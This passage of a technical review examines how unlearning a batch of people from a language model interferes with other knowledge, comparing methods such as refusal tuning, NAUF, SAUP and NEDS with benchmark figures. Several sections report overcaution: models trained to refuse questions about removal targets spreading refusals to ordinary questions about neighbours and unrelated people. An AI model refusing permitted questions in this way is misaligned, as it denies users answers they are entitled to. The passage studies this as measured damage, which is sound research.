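A model's representations of two people can also overlap because the model has a limited number of dimensions. A hidden state, the list of numbers a model computes at each layer for each token, has a few thousand dimensions in models of this size. The model has to represent far more people, places and ideas than that, so it can't give each one a direction at right angles to all the others. It stores them along overlapping directions, which is known as *superposition*.

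Overlapping hidden states contribute directly to the gradient product. For one token in one layer, the gradient of the weights is the outer product $\delta a^{\top}$, where $a$ is the activity entering the layer and $\delta$ is the error signal that training sends back. For two people the product is

$$\langle \delta_i a_i^{\top},\,\delta_j a_j^{\top}\rangle=(\delta_i\cdot\delta_j)\,(a_i\cdot a_j).$$

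A step on one person does nothing to another through a layer where their incoming activities are at right angles. If the activities overlap, the effect also depends on the error signals. This may partly explain why similarity of hidden states predicted forgetting less well than the gradient product did in the Enron test.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, measure the overlap between two entities layer by layer. They put each name into the same set of prompts, read the hidden states at the name's tokens, and average them over the prompts. Using the same prompts keeps differences in wording from affecting the comparison.

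They then *whiten* the states. Raw hidden states mostly point in similar directions whatever they represent, so nearly any two have a high cosine. Whitening rescales the directions so that those with the most variation no longer dominate:

$$\tilde h_e^{(l)}=\big(C^{(l)}\big)^{-1/2}h_e^{(l)},$$

where $h_e^{(l)}$ is the averaged state of entity $e$ in layer $l$, and $C^{(l)}$ is the covariance matrix over all the entities. As a made-up example, take the states $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$, which have a cosine of 0.98. If whitening divides the first coordinate by 10, they become $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and the cosine is 0. Li and colleagues count two entities as superposed if the cosine after whitening is at least 0.9 in any layer.

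Superposed pairs often have little visible connection. Across about 10,000 such pairs, peak overlap averaged 0.99, but the names shared few letter sequences (0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1). A separate language model rated the names as moderately similar in meaning, at 0.66. The measured overlap depends on the prompt. For 30 pairs from one dataset, the cosine in the layers that had passed the threshold was almost 1 for the name alone, but averaged 0.26 when the name was part of a question. Comparison pairs averaged 0.13.

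### Requests of equal size

Li and colleagues then measured how removal affects entities that overlap with the request but are not part of it. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with two unlearning methods in three subject areas: general facts, medical terms and demographic groups. A judge model scored the answers about each entity from 0 to 1. For comparison, they made random requests with the same number of entities. The table gives averages over the twelve combinations.

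| Fall in knowledge score | Request chosen for overlap | Random request of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested entities | 0.331 | 0.052 |
| Unrelated entities meant to stay | 0.082 | 0.027 |

Scores for unrequested entities fell more than six times as much when those entities overlapped with the request, and the drop could exceed the intended one. With gradient ascent on medical terms, the Llama model's score fell by 0.288 for the requested entities and by 0.325 for the overlapping ones outside the request. The effect was weaker on Qwen, where scores for the unrequested entities fell by between 0.145 and 0.358.

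Li and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison, which is that they matched the requests by size but not by how much of the requested material the model forgot. The overlapping requests may have done more damage because they changed the model more in general. The losses among unrelated entities suggest that they did change it more, at 0.082 for overlapping requests against 0.027 for random ones. But this can't fully explain the difference, because the unrequested entities lost about four times as much as the unrelated ones under overlapping requests and about twice as much under random requests.

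These results seem to disagree with the low correlation of 0.36 for hidden states in the Enron test, but the two studies measured different things. Chen and colleagues averaged raw cosines over the whole forget set, which may hide a few very close pairs. Li and colleagues whitened the states and looked at extreme cases. Hidden-state similarity could therefore be a good warning for the closest pairs even if it is a poor guide to most others.

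The experiment covers many kinds of entities, not just people, so applying its result to a list of celebrities is an inference. If the result does apply, removing fifty people would create many more chances of a strong overlap with someone outside the list than removing one. Overlaps between two people on the list would help to remove both. Li and colleagues also propose a way to repair unintended losses after unlearning.

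### Whether one person's return brings back the others

Retraining on removed material reverses the sign of the first-order formula. A step that lowers the loss on person $i$ changes the loss on person $j$ by about $-\eta\,g_i\cdot g_j$. If removing one person helped remove another, retraining on either could therefore help restore the model's knowledge of the other. This could happen by accident, for example if a developer later fine-tunes the model on news that mentions one of the fifty.

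*RepSelect* gives a reason to take the risk seriously. It identified the main directions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model's activity on text about biological hazards. When the model was fine-tuned on this text, 34 percent of the change within the analysed directions lay in the top 50. Four common unlearning methods put 33 to 41 percent of their changes there, so unlearning and retraining mostly worked on the same broad directions. The paper's own method put only about 6 percent in the top 50.

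The paper's experiment with ten RWKU people, however, tests whether retraining on some text about a group brings back other facts about that group, not whether retraining on one person brings back facts about another. The researchers removed all ten people at once, retrained the model on a random half of the 801 passages, and tested it with 164 fill-in-the-blank sentences about the same ten people. A random half would have included passages about nearly all of them. On this test, for each of three models, the probability of the correct answers fell at least four times as far below the original model's with *RepSelect* as with the best of five other methods. A test of whether people affect one another would retrain the model on passages about five of the ten and test it on the other five.

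*Unlearning That Lasts* tested whether retraining a model on some removed topics brings back others, using historical events instead of people. The paper used JensUn to remove five topics, including the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars, from a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. The model was then retrained on the questions about two of the topics and asked 60 questions about the other three. It answered 3 correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. Before unlearning, it had answered 76 of the 100 questions on all five topics correctly, so retraining on two topics brought back only a small part of its knowledge of the others.

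Retraining within a single topic restored about as little. After removing only the 20 Salem questions, the researchers retrained the model on 10 of them and tested it on the other 10. It answered one correctly. These numbers are too small to show whether retraining on the same topic restores more than retraining on a different one.

JensUn is probably a favourable case. The same paper retrained models from several methods on 200 general-knowledge questions unrelated to the removed events, and on questions about related events from the retain set. The table gives worst-case forget accuracy in percent for models with the default amount of unlearning.

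| Method | After unlearning | After unrelated questions | After retain-set questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 2 | 51 | 53 |
| KL version of JensUn | 1 | 40 | 51 |
| JensUn | 0 | 3 | 23 |

With gradient difference, the model recovered two thirds of the original 76 percent after retraining on data that contained none of the removed material. Retraining it on one person from the list would presumably also restore its knowledge of the others, though *Unlearning That Lasts* tested retraining on removed topics only with JensUn. Doubling the number of unlearning steps lowered JensUn's 23 percent to 3 but left gradient difference at 53.

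### The experiment that would measure it directly

None of these experiments removes a batch of real people and measures the effect of each person's removal on each of the others. With $f_j(S)$ again standing for the share of questions about person $j$ that the model still answers after the removal of everyone in $S$, the interference of person $i$ with person $j$ inside a batch $B$ is

$$I_{i\to j}(B)=f_j(B)-f_j(B\setminus\{i\}).$$

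A negative value means that having $i$ on the list helped to remove $j$. In the closest existing evidence, Wuerkaixi and colleagues found that removing some invented authors made the model less sure of later ones. That interference was also helpful, but it occurred between groups removed one after another.

A full set of values for ten people would take eleven training runs, one with everybody and one without each person in turn. *Unlearning That Lasts* reports 45 to 60 minutes for a ten-person JensUn run, so eleven runs would take between 8 and 11 hours. Each run would need the same number of updates, because otherwise leaving a person out would also shorten the training. The runs would also need to be repeated, because chance differences between them could look like interference. RWKU has so few questions per person that a single answer to a plain question changes a person's score by about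 7 points, so the probability of the correct answer would be a better measure than the share of correct answers.

A test that needs less compute could use the 100 models from Jin and colleagues' single-target experiment and question each one about the 99 people it was not trained to forget. This would show which pairs help or hinder each other's removal, and whether gradient products predict this for celebrities as well as they did for email addresses. It would not show what happens when everyone is removed at once.

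## Damage to people and facts that should have stayed

The overlaps that let one removal help another also damage what the model knows about people who were meant to stay. How much of the surrounding knowledge survives depends on the removal method and on how closely that knowledge relates to the people being removed. The measured damage also depends on the questions used to test the model.

### Three distances from a target

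*Same-document facts* appear in the text about the target but concern something else, such as the town of Rantzau on Wilhelm Wattenbach's Wikipedia page. A method that makes the whole page less likely also trains the model directly against the facts about the town. *Linked people and works* have their own pages, and the forget set may not contain the facts on those pages, but damage can still reach them through the weights they share with the target. *Unrelated people*, such as Elon Musk when the target is Wattenbach, have no evident connection to the target.

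| Distance | Example | RWKU | WPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-document facts | Rantzau, for Wattenbach | No separate questions | Partly covered by the "hard-retain" questions |
| Linked people and works | Zayn Malik, for Taylor Swift | About 57 neighbour probes per target | About 18 "hard-retain" questions per target |
| Unrelated people | Elon Musk, for Wattenbach | No separate questions | 493 "general-retain" questions, the same for every target |

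WPU includes questions about both linked and unrelated entities, but its results don't show the effect of distance. The unrelated people are among the most viewed on Wikipedia, while a linked page may describe a small town, so the two groups also differ in how well known they are. The reference answers about linked entities are almost three times as long, which makes full recall harder for any model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues also combine both sets of questions into a single utility score.

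Their sample answers do show more damage to a linked fact than to a distant one. One target was the Italian humanist Benedetto Varchi. Given a linked question about which industries helped the town of Montevarchi grow under the Medici, the model trained with gradient ascent repeated one meaningless word, and the NPO model wrote about Montepulciano, a different town. Both models still answered correctly that Donald Trump had hosted *The Apprentice*. This fits the idea that damage falls with distance from the target, but the models may also have failed on Montevarchi because it is far more obscure than Trump or because its name contains the target's surname.

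### Neighbour scores next to forget scores

A neighbour score means little without the matching forget score, because a model that forgets nobody loses no points on neighbours. The table gives Jin and colleagues' single-target results for Llama 3. The last column divides the points lost on neighbours by the points lost on the target.

| Method | Forget score | Neighbour score | Neighbour loss per point forgotten |
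|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.6 | 90.7 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 41.9 | 79.0 | 0.31 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 | 0.34 |
| Refusal tuning | 33.1 | 67.4 | 0.50 |
| DPO | 41.9 | 55.2 | 0.94 |

Gradient ascent did less damage than NPO, but it also made the model forget less, and the two methods did about the same damage for each point of forgetting. Gradient ascent and DPO reached the same forget score, but DPO's neighbour score was 24 points lower. The highest neighbour score of any trained model, 86.7, came from a version of NPO that trains only a small set of added weights. That version left the forget score at 69.7.

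The same caution applies to the ten-person batch on Phi-3 Mini in *Unlearning That Lasts*. All figures are percentages of questions answered correctly, using worst-case scores for the targets and average scores for the neighbours.

| Method | Questions about targets | Neighbour blanks | Neighbour questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.6 | 59.6 | 60.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.3 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
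| Gradient difference | 22.1 | 36.4 | 40.4 |
| DPO | 42.0 | 34.0 | 24.4 |
| NPO | 50.4 | 38.8 | 38.0 |
| SimNPO | 42.7 | 44.0 | 45.6 |
| Refusal tuning | 74.8 | 60.4 | 59.2 |
| JensUn | 6.1 | 40.8 | 42.4 |

Refusal tuning removed almost nothing about the targets, so it also kept almost everything about the neighbours. Of the methods in the table, JensUn best combines removing facts about the targets with keeping facts about the neighbours. SimNPO left seven times as many questions about the targets answerable as JensUn did. It scored slightly higher on neighbour questions, but that difference could be chance, since each score rests on roughly 280 questions and has a standard error of about 3 points.

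Changing the learning rate can reverse the ranking of two methods. In the table, DPO does more damage to neighbours than NPO. At half that learning rate, the model could still answer 51.1 percent of the target questions after DPO, about the same as the 50.4 percent after NPO, but it answered 44.8 percent of the neighbour questions, compared with 38.0 percent after NPO. So at roughly equal forgetting, DPO may have done less damage than NPO on this batch, although it clearly did more in the single-target runs on Llama 3.

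*Unlearning That Lasts* attributes the low neighbour scores to the retain set, which covered other celebrities but not the people and works linked to the targets. In the paper's experiment on historical events, the retain set was much closer to the removed material. For the Challenger disaster, it included questions about Apollo 11, and the retain test covered other space missions, such as Apollo 17. In that experiment, JensUn lowered accuracy on the retain test only from 60.1 to 56.0 percent. The two experiments also used different models and kinds of training text, so the retain set may not explain the whole difference.

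### Refusals and lost facts

A model can fail a neighbour probe because it no longer knows the answer or because it has learned to refuse. Refusing can lower the score a lot, as one method in the RWKU study shows. Jin and colleagues prompted Llama 3 to behave as if it had never known the target. The prompt left the weights unchanged, so the model lost no knowledge, but its neighbour score fell from 90.7 to 55.7.

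Over-refusal probably explains most of the neighbour damage from refusal tuning too. The method lowered the score on neighbour questions from 85.3 to 45.6, but the score on neighbour blanks only from 95.6 to 86.9. The blanks are often easy, since many of them ask only for half of a name, as in "Francis Ford ___". That can't be the reason for the gap, however, because the other methods did similar damage in both formats:

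| Method | Points lost on neighbour blanks | Points lost on neighbour questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 11.0 | 11.7 |
| NPO | 19.6 | 15.4 |
| DPO | 36.4 | 34.0 |
| Refusal tuning | 8.7 | 39.7 |

The model may therefore have learned to refuse questions about more than the target. The sample answers fit this. One target was Mark Cuban, and one of his neighbours was the company Broadcast.com. After refusal tuning, the model could still complete a sentence with the company's original name, AudioNet, but when asked how much Yahoo had paid for the company, it replied only "NOANSWER". The models trained with gradient ascent and NPO got both prompts wrong. On the second, the gradient ascent model put the price at $4.4 billion instead of $5.7 billion, and the NPO model denied that Yahoo had bought the company.

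For someone who wants the answer, a refusal and a lost fact are equally useless, but a false answer is worse because it misleads. Scoring can hide refusals of questions the model should have answered. In WPU, GPT-4 rates the quality of answers about linked entities and is instructed to give the top mark to replies such as "I can't help with that". Only the other part of the score, which compares the words with the reference answer, penalises these refusals.

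The effect of refusal tuning on neighbours also seems to change with the number of people. It nearly halved the score on neighbour questions in the single-target runs, but Jin and colleagues report no significant impact on neighbours in batches of 10 to 50. The more likely reason is the milder training in the batch runs, since adding targets should not protect neighbours. The model may first learn to refuse questions about the targets and only later extend this to other people, so shorter training would stop before the refusals spread. Scoring the neighbour questions after each pass over the data would test this.

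Other experiments with several targets had worse results. In Zare Zade and colleagues' small cohort, refusals seem to have spread to the neighbours. In WPU, they spread to unrelated questions, even though Liu, Zhang and colleagues also trained the model to answer ordinary questions correctly. The good result in the RWKU batches may therefore depend on the settings used there.

JensUn also trains the model towards a refusal, so *Unlearning That Lasts* checked whether the refusals spread. The check used the experiment on historical events and covered 400 questions about related events, each in ten wordings. Of the 4,000 answers, 3.4 percent were refusals and another 0.8 percent were repeated fragments of a refusal, for a total of 4.2 percent. The rate ranged from 0.5 percent for space missions to 9.0 percent for events related to the Cod Wars.

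These 400 questions were in the retain set, so JensUn had trained the model to keep its original answers to them. The rate is probably higher for related questions outside the retain set, and higher still for questions about neighbours of real people when the retain set covers only other celebrities. No similar count exists for the ten-person batch, so it is unclear how much of JensUn's 18-point loss on neighbour questions comes from refusals.

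### Facts that pass to somebody else

Some sample answers in the RWKU study falsely attach a fact about the removed person to somebody else with the same first name. Neighbour probes don't measure this kind of damage. After NPO removed Taylor Swift, the model claimed that the actor Taylor Lautner, "not Taylor Swift", had gone to Swift's school in Wyomissing, Pennsylvania. After NPO removed Paris Hilton, the model described Paris Bennett, a contestant on *American Idol*, as the great-granddaughter of the hotel founder Conrad Hilton.

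RWKU's scoring would count these answers as failures to forget. The reply about Lautner contains the school's full name, and the reply about Bennett contains the words "Paris" and "Hilton" in the right order, so both would get the maximum recall score. Neither answer would lower a neighbour score, even though both give false information about people who had made no removal request.

Jin and colleagues observe that gradient ascent, DPO and NPO tend to produce wrong answers, while refusal tuning produces refusals, but they don't count how often these wrong answers attach a fact to another real person. A provider could check for this by searching the answers to forget questions for names the original model did not give.

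### How damage falls with distance

In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured the effect of distance directly, using Wikipedia passages instead of people. They sorted passages into ten topics and built 100 forget sets of 50 passages, each from a single topic. They removed each set from a separate copy of the original model and measured how much the perplexity rose on the forget set, on other passages about the same topic, and on passages about the other nine topics.

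Gradient ascent on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model raised perplexity by a factor of 5.20 on the forget set, 3.80 on text about the same topic and 2.42 on text about other topics. The order was the same for a Qwen model and for two other methods, including NPO. Those two methods raised perplexity much less, by a factor of at most 1.65 even on the forget set.

The logarithm of perplexity is the average loss per token, so these factors correspond to loss increases of roughly 1.65, 1.34 and 0.88. Loss on passages about unrelated topics therefore rose more than half as much as loss on the forget set. This experiment used gradient ascent without a retain term, which makes it a harsh case.

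Su and colleagues also gave the Llama models trained with gradient ascent a multiple-choice test on the passages, because perplexity doesn't measure whether a model can still answer questions.

| Passages | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 61.4 | 52.1 | 9.3 |
| Same topic | 57.9 | 54.3 | 3.6 |
| Other topics | 59.0 | 56.2 | 2.9 |

The order is again the same, but the results for the same topic and other topics differ little. Most of the decline with distance occurs between the forget set and everything else. Some of the damage may therefore be a general loss of ability that affects all subjects about equally, with a smaller extra loss close to the target. The forgetting was also weak, since the model still answered 52.1 percent of the questions about the forget set correctly.

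Part of this damage can be predicted before unlearning begins. Su and colleagues trained statistical models to estimate what share of the damage would reach a given set of passages. Comparisons between those passages and the text to be unlearned, for example in meaning, vocabulary and length, were more informative than the properties of either set alone. For gradient ascent on Llama, the best statistical model explained 71 percent of the variation on a topic it had not seen. A provider could screen a list of people and their neighbours in the same way, but the method would first need testing on people.

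A batch of people can also be more varied than these forget sets, which each covered one topic. A list of fifty celebrities might include actors, singers, athletes and politicians. Someone who has nothing to do with Stephen King may be close to another person on the list. The people safest from damage are those far from every target, and there are fewer of them as the list grows.

### Neighbours of a whole list

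In a batch, a neighbour can be linked to several targets. RWKU treats *The Godfather* as a neighbour of Marlon Brando, and it would be just as close to Al Pacino if both actors were on the list. The earlier example with invented gradients shows how these links can add up. With fifty targets and a cosine of 0.1 between any two people, each target's loss rose by 0.118 times the step size.

Suppose the film's gradient has a cosine of 0.5 with the gradient of each target it is linked to, and 0.1 with those of all the others. With one link, the film's loss rises by 0.108, slightly less than a target's. With three links, it rises by 0.124, more than a target's. If Brando were the only target, the film's loss would rise only half as much as his. Removing a batch of people could therefore raise the loss on a well-connected neighbour more than on the people themselves.

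A neighbour of one target may also be a target, as with King and Jack Nicholson. When Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 write the neighbour probes, they told it that the questions "must not involve the target", but they named only one target at a time. If the model correctly forgets such a neighbour, the neighbour score falls, and a method that forgets nobody looks better by comparison.

Jin and colleagues don't report how many neighbours have links to several targets or how many are targets themselves. It is still possible to calculate how the second problem grows with the batch. Suppose that one of King's neighbours is among RWKU's 200 people, and that a tester picks the rest of King's batch at random. The chance that the neighbour is in the batch is $(N-1)/199$, where $N$ is the number of people removed:

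| People removed | Chance that the neighbour is also a target |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5% |
| 50 | 25% |
| 200 | 100% |

The last row applies to SHRED, whose forget set covers everyone in RWKU. There could be many such neighbours, because Jin and colleagues chose linked pages partly by popularity and the 200 targets are among the most popular people on Wikipedia. A tester can avoid the problem by leaving out every neighbour probe that is about a person on the list or has one as its answer. The tester should leave the same probes out when scoring the original model, so that both scores cover the same questions.

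Even with the right questions, an average can hide serious damage to a few people's neighbours. With JensUn, average accuracy on neighbour questions across the ten people fell from 60.8 to 42.4 percent. The model might have lost about 30 percent of its correct answers about each person's neighbours. But the average would be almost the same, 42.6 percent, if the model had lost every correct answer about the neighbours of three people and none about those of the other seven.

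## Methods that keep the people in a batch apart

Gradient ascent lowers the probability of every word on a person's page, including words about other people and places. Refusal tuning teaches the model nearly the same reply for everyone on the list. Neither loss includes information about which facts belong to which person. Some newer methods add this information using the target's name, a measurement of overlap inside the model, or a list of nearby facts. Another approach edits the model's answers without changing its weights.

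### Twenty invented names

Liu, Zhang and colleagues extend an earlier method called Who's Harry Potter, which trains a model to treat a famous name as if it belonged to somebody unknown. Their version uses 20 unknown names. One sentence on Wilhelm Wattenbach's Wikipedia page might begin "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in 1819 in the town of" and continue with "Rantzau". The method handles it in five steps:

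1. Replace Wattenbach's name with an invented one, such as Paul Marston, and add an instruction to complete a passage about Marston.
2. Record the probability that the original model gives to every possible next token.
3. Wherever the model predicts the invented name, move that probability to Wattenbach's name.
4. Repeat with 19 other invented names and average the 20 sets of probabilities.
5. Train the model to give these averaged probabilities for the sentence with Wattenbach's real name in it.

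If $p_i$ is the original model's prediction with the $i$-th name, after step 3, the target and the loss are

$$\hat p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20}p_i(y\mid x),\qquad \ell_f=\sum_{k}D_{\text{KL}}\big(\hat p(\cdot\mid x_{1:k})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{1:k})\big),$$

where $x_{1:k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the page. For a batch, the loss is the average over all the people.

The original model has no information about Paul Marston, so its predictions for his birthplace are guesses, and training moves the model from "Rantzau" towards them. The fact that Rantzau is in Holstein survives because the method never replaces the name of the town. The original model gives "Holstein" about the same probability whether the page is about Wattenbach or Marston, so the model already matches its training target on that word and the gradient is close to zero.

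Step 3 prevents the model from changing the subject. In a test with well-known replacement names, Liu, Zhang and colleagues left this step out and replaced the actor Dany Robin's name with Donald Trump's. When asked for Robin's birth name, the trained model replied that Donald Trump's birth name is Donald John Trump.

Averaging predictions over several invented names makes the model less likely to invent a new life for the person. Suppose that for each of 20 names, the original model gives some town a probability of 0.40 and a vague continuation 0.05. If the towns all differ, each averages 0.02, while the vague continuation stays at 0.05 and becomes the most likely. The trained model is also vague when answering questions, although the training used only Wikipedia pages. After the removal of Benedetto Varchi, the version with a single replacement name called him a Swiss-Italian physician,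 while the version with 20 names replied that it could find no information about him.

The largest test removed all 100 WPU people together from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The method did well on forgetting, utility, response quality, resistance to attack and avoiding invented facts, while every baseline fell short on at least one of these. It did not use a retain set, although gradient ascent and NPO did. The scores for this batch are only relative, so they do not measure how much the model still knew about the 100 people. According to the text, the model answered over 90 percent of the questions by saying the information was unavailable, but the figure is 84 percent in raw scores elsewhere in the paper. The higher figure may come from the relative charts or from a different batch size.

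The method needs little computation. For 100 pages of about 1,100 tokens each, the original model makes roughly 2.2 million predictions, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues report an average training time of under ten minutes on two A6000 graphics processors. They acknowledge some loss of utility. The method worked almost as well on made-up biographies of the targets, so a person asking for removal would not have to supply true facts about themselves.

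WPU leaves out celebrities, and a list of them could raise two problems. First, the rest of the page may reveal who the person is. If a text says that Paul Marston wrote *The Shining*, the original model may still use what it learned about Stephen King. The instruction in step 1 is meant to counter this, but the model has much more to disregard about King than about Wattenbach.

The other problem arises only in batches. On King's page, the method replaces only King's name, so the training target still has Jack Nicholson playing Jack Torrance. If Nicholson is also on the list, training on King's page reinforces a fact that the model is supposed to forget from Nicholson's page. A provider could probably avoid this by replacing every listed name on every page.

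### A refusal that contains the name

In plain refusal tuning, the model can easily lower its loss by answering "I don't know" to any question about a person. Liu, Zhu and colleagues try to prevent this with their Name-Aware Unlearning Framework (NAUF), published together with RETURN. The training answer names the person, as in "I'm afraid I can't help with inquiries about Darrell Hammond," so the model has to use the name in the question to produce the right refusal.

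NAUF also creates extra questions by swapping names. For example, it changes a question about the poet Robert Burns's nationality to ask about the comedian Darrell Hammond, who is on the removal list, and pairs it with a refusal. NAUF also swaps in the names of people who should stay, such as the musician Brian Eno, but pairs those questions with the original model's answers. Because both groups share the same kinds of question, the model has to use the name to decide whether to refuse.

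In the main experiment, NAUF protected about 47 people at once in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The forget score is the percentage fall in accuracy on questions about them, and the retain score is the percentage of the original accuracy that remains on questions about other people. NAUF had a forget score of 93.7 and a retain score of 67.8, for an average of 80.76. Liu, Zhu and colleagues report this as a 5.65-point gain over the best baseline, refusal tuning, which scored 89.7 and 60.6, for an average of 75.11. The untouched model averages 50, because its forget score is 0 and its retain score is 100.

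The 5.65-point difference is between runs with different retain losses. When both methods used a KL retain loss, NAUF led refusal tuning by 6.65 points, or by about 5 without the swapped questions. When both used ordinary training on the retain set, NAUF led by 3.54 points, but without the swapped questions it trailed by 1.9. Putting the name in the refusal is therefore not always enough.

The experiment also covered other batch sizes, up to about 93 people, with the KL retain loss throughout.

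| People protected | NAUF: forget / retain | Refusal tuning: forget / retain |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 | 93.3 / 28.5 | 96.7 / 22.9 |
| About 23 | 95.0 / 67.6 | 86.9 / 26.2 |
| About 47 | 93.7 / 67.8 | 96.2 / 52.0 |
| About 93 | 93.5 / 71.3 | 43.0 / 75.1 |

NAUF's forget score hardly changes from 5 people to 93, which is one of the better results for any batch of real people. Its retain score rises, but this does not mean that larger batches do less damage, because each pass used as many retain examples as forget examples, so a longer list also gave the model more training on questions about other people. With only five people on the list, the model lost over 70 percent of its accuracy on everybody else. A provider with a short list would need to use more retain examples than forget examples. The drop to 43.0 for refusal tuning is harder to explain, since the previous row shows 96.2.

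Even in the 93-person run, NAUF reduces the model's accuracy on people it was meant to keep by more than a quarter. General ability declines much less, with average accuracy on five standard tests falling from 62.5 to 60.8 in the 47-person run. Each run takes one to two hours on two A100 processors.

Like plain refusal tuning, NAUF never trains against the true answer. RETURN tests the model only with questions, so it would miss facts that the model still gives when completing a sentence. The refusals also weaken privacy, because a reply that the model is "unable to discuss Darrell Hammond" suggests that Hammond is on the list. A model that claims ignorance reveals less.

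*UniErase* uses one shared token to trigger refusals for every target, instead of a separate refusal for each. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025) add this token to the vocabulary and train only its representation, so that the model says it doesn't know the answer to any question followed by the token. They then edit a few weight matrices so that the model produces the token after each question on the forget list. They restrict the edit to directions that should not affect what the model retains, and it changes about 3.66 percent of the parameters. They report good results for batches of both invented and real-world knowledge, but their main figures come from TOFU's invented authors, where *UniErase* retained about four times as much general ability as the baseline that forgot most. Because the edit redirects particular questions without erasing the facts behind them, it is important to test the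 method with rephrased questions.

### Repair after the damage

Identifying two people by name does not keep them apart if their representations overlap inside the model. Li, Zhu and colleagues, who measured such overlap and showed how far damage can spread, propose a repair procedure called Superposition-Aware Unlearning Protection (SAUP). The provider first lists the entities to protect and checks which of them overlap with the entities to be removed. It then runs any unlearning method. Afterwards, it trains the model again to restore the protected entities at risk while keeping the removed ones suppressed.

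The repair has to avoid restoring both, and it minimises four terms together:

$$\mathcal L=w_1\mathcal L_V-w_2\mathcal L_U+w_3\mathcal L_R+w_4\mathcal L_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\mathcal L_V$ is the loss on the protected entities at risk, $\mathcal L_R$ the loss on unrelated entities, and $\mathcal L_U$ the loss on the requested entities that overlap with the protected ones. The minus sign makes the second term gradient ascent, and the weights $w_1$ to $w_4$ set how much each term counts. The last term is the *decoupling loss*. For a protected entity $v$ and a requested entity $u$, it adds up

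$$\max\big(0,\ \cos(\tilde h_v^{(l)},\tilde h_u^{(l)})\big)$$

over the layers $l$ where the two overlap and the layers next to them, with $\tilde h$ standing for the whitened hidden states. The loss is zero once the states are at right angles. Its gradient acts only on the requested entity's state, so the repair pushes that state away and leaves the protected one where it is.

SAUP also changes the gradient directly. Let $g_V$ and $g_U$ be the gradients of $\mathcal L_V$ and $\mathcal L_U$. If they point in similar directions, a step that restores the protected entity restores the requested one too. SAUP therefore subtracts the shared part:

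$$g_V^{\perp}=g_V-\max\left(0,\ \frac{g_V\cdot g_U}{\|g_U\|^2}\right)g_U$$

When the two gradients are aligned, the result is at right angles to $g_U$, so a small step along it leaves the loss on the requested entity unchanged. However, the projection slows recovery, and it helps least when the two entities are most entangled. If the cosine between the gradients is $c$, a step with the same step-size setting restores only $1-c^2$ times as much as it would without the projection. That is 75 percent at a cosine of 0.5 but only 29 percent at 0.84, the overlap measured for the sentences about Paris and Madrid.

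The results show that the separation is incomplete. The table gives judge scores, from 0 to 1, on the general facts test for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 after gradient ascent.

| Entities | Original model | After unlearning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested but overlapping | 0.842 | 0.498 | 0.800 |
| Requested | 0.830 | 0.377 | 0.590 |
| Unrelated | 0.760 | 0.588 | 0.687 |

The repair recovered 88 percent of what the unrequested entities had lost, but it also undid 47 percent of the intended forgetting, which is a serious failure for a provider that has to honour a removal request. How much forgetting it undid depended on the subject. In the test on demographic groups, which also used gradient ascent, the repair again recovered 88 percent of the unintended loss but undid only 19 percent of the intended forgetting. Across the six Llama tests, the share undone ranged from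 19 to 54 percent.

Some of the added terms clearly help. In a separate comparison on demographic groups after NPO, training only on the damaged entities raised their score to 0.883 and the score of the entities requested for removal to 0.583. With the full procedure, the damaged entities scored 0.800 and the requested ones 0.367. Without the decoupling loss, the requested entities scored 0.450. No run left out only the projection, so its contribution is unclear.

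Li, Zhu and colleagues give the size of a request as the number of removed entities per entity at risk, so their requests are hard to compare with a batch of 50 people. When they measured the damage before any repair, the loss to a single unrequested demographic group on Llama grew from 0.117 with one overlapping removal to 0.417 with sixteen. On Qwen, the loss stopped growing at about eight removals. A longer list could therefore leave more damage to repair.

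The provider also has to decide beforehand whom to protect, and this step is hard to skip. Li, Zhu and colleagues tried to find damage afterwards by asking the model to define each protected entity, but on Llama after NPO this missed between 25 and 35 percent of the entities that the overlap measurement had flagged. The provider also has to keep some text about the people who asked for removal after unlearning ends, because the repair trains against it.

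### Neighbours in the training data

Preventing the damage might be cheaper than repairing it. Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, do this with Neighborhood-Expanded Distribution Shaping (NEDS), which takes facts close to the target from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, and trains the model to keep them during unlearning. For a target question $x_t$ with answer $y_t$, the loss is

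$$\mathcal L=\ell_{\text{NPO}}(x_t,y_t)+\lambda\sum_{n=1}^{10}w_n\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y_n\mid x_n)\big],$$

where the sum covers ten neighbouring facts and $w_n$ is the weight of each. The second term gives neighbours the protection that the usual objective lacks.

The main tests remove single facts, such as Albert Einstein's Nobel Prize, and check that the model keeps other facts about the same subject. The benchmark has 180 direct questions for training. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, NEDS and plain NPO both removed nearly all the targeted facts, with forgetting scores of 1.000 and 0.992. NEDS scored 0.839 on the facts to keep, against NPO's 0.717. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, NPO scored higher on the facts to keep, at 0.938 against 0.698 for NEDS, but it removed far less, with a forgetting score of 0.635 against 1.000.

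The Mistral result is the fairer comparison because forgetting is nearly equal. However, the untouched Mistral model scored only 0.653 on the facts to keep. Unlearning is very unlikely to have taught it those facts, so part of the increase over that score probably comes from answers that match the reference wording better.

Removing a person such as Einstein is a different task, because all the facts about him would have to go. NEDS did badly at this on the RWKU celebrities. It lowered Llama 3's forget score from 79.6 to 50.9, but it also lowered the neighbour score from 90.7 to 57.7. The neighbour score therefore fell 1.15 points for each point the forget score fell, compared with 0.40 for the version of NPO that, like NEDS, trains only a small set of added weights.

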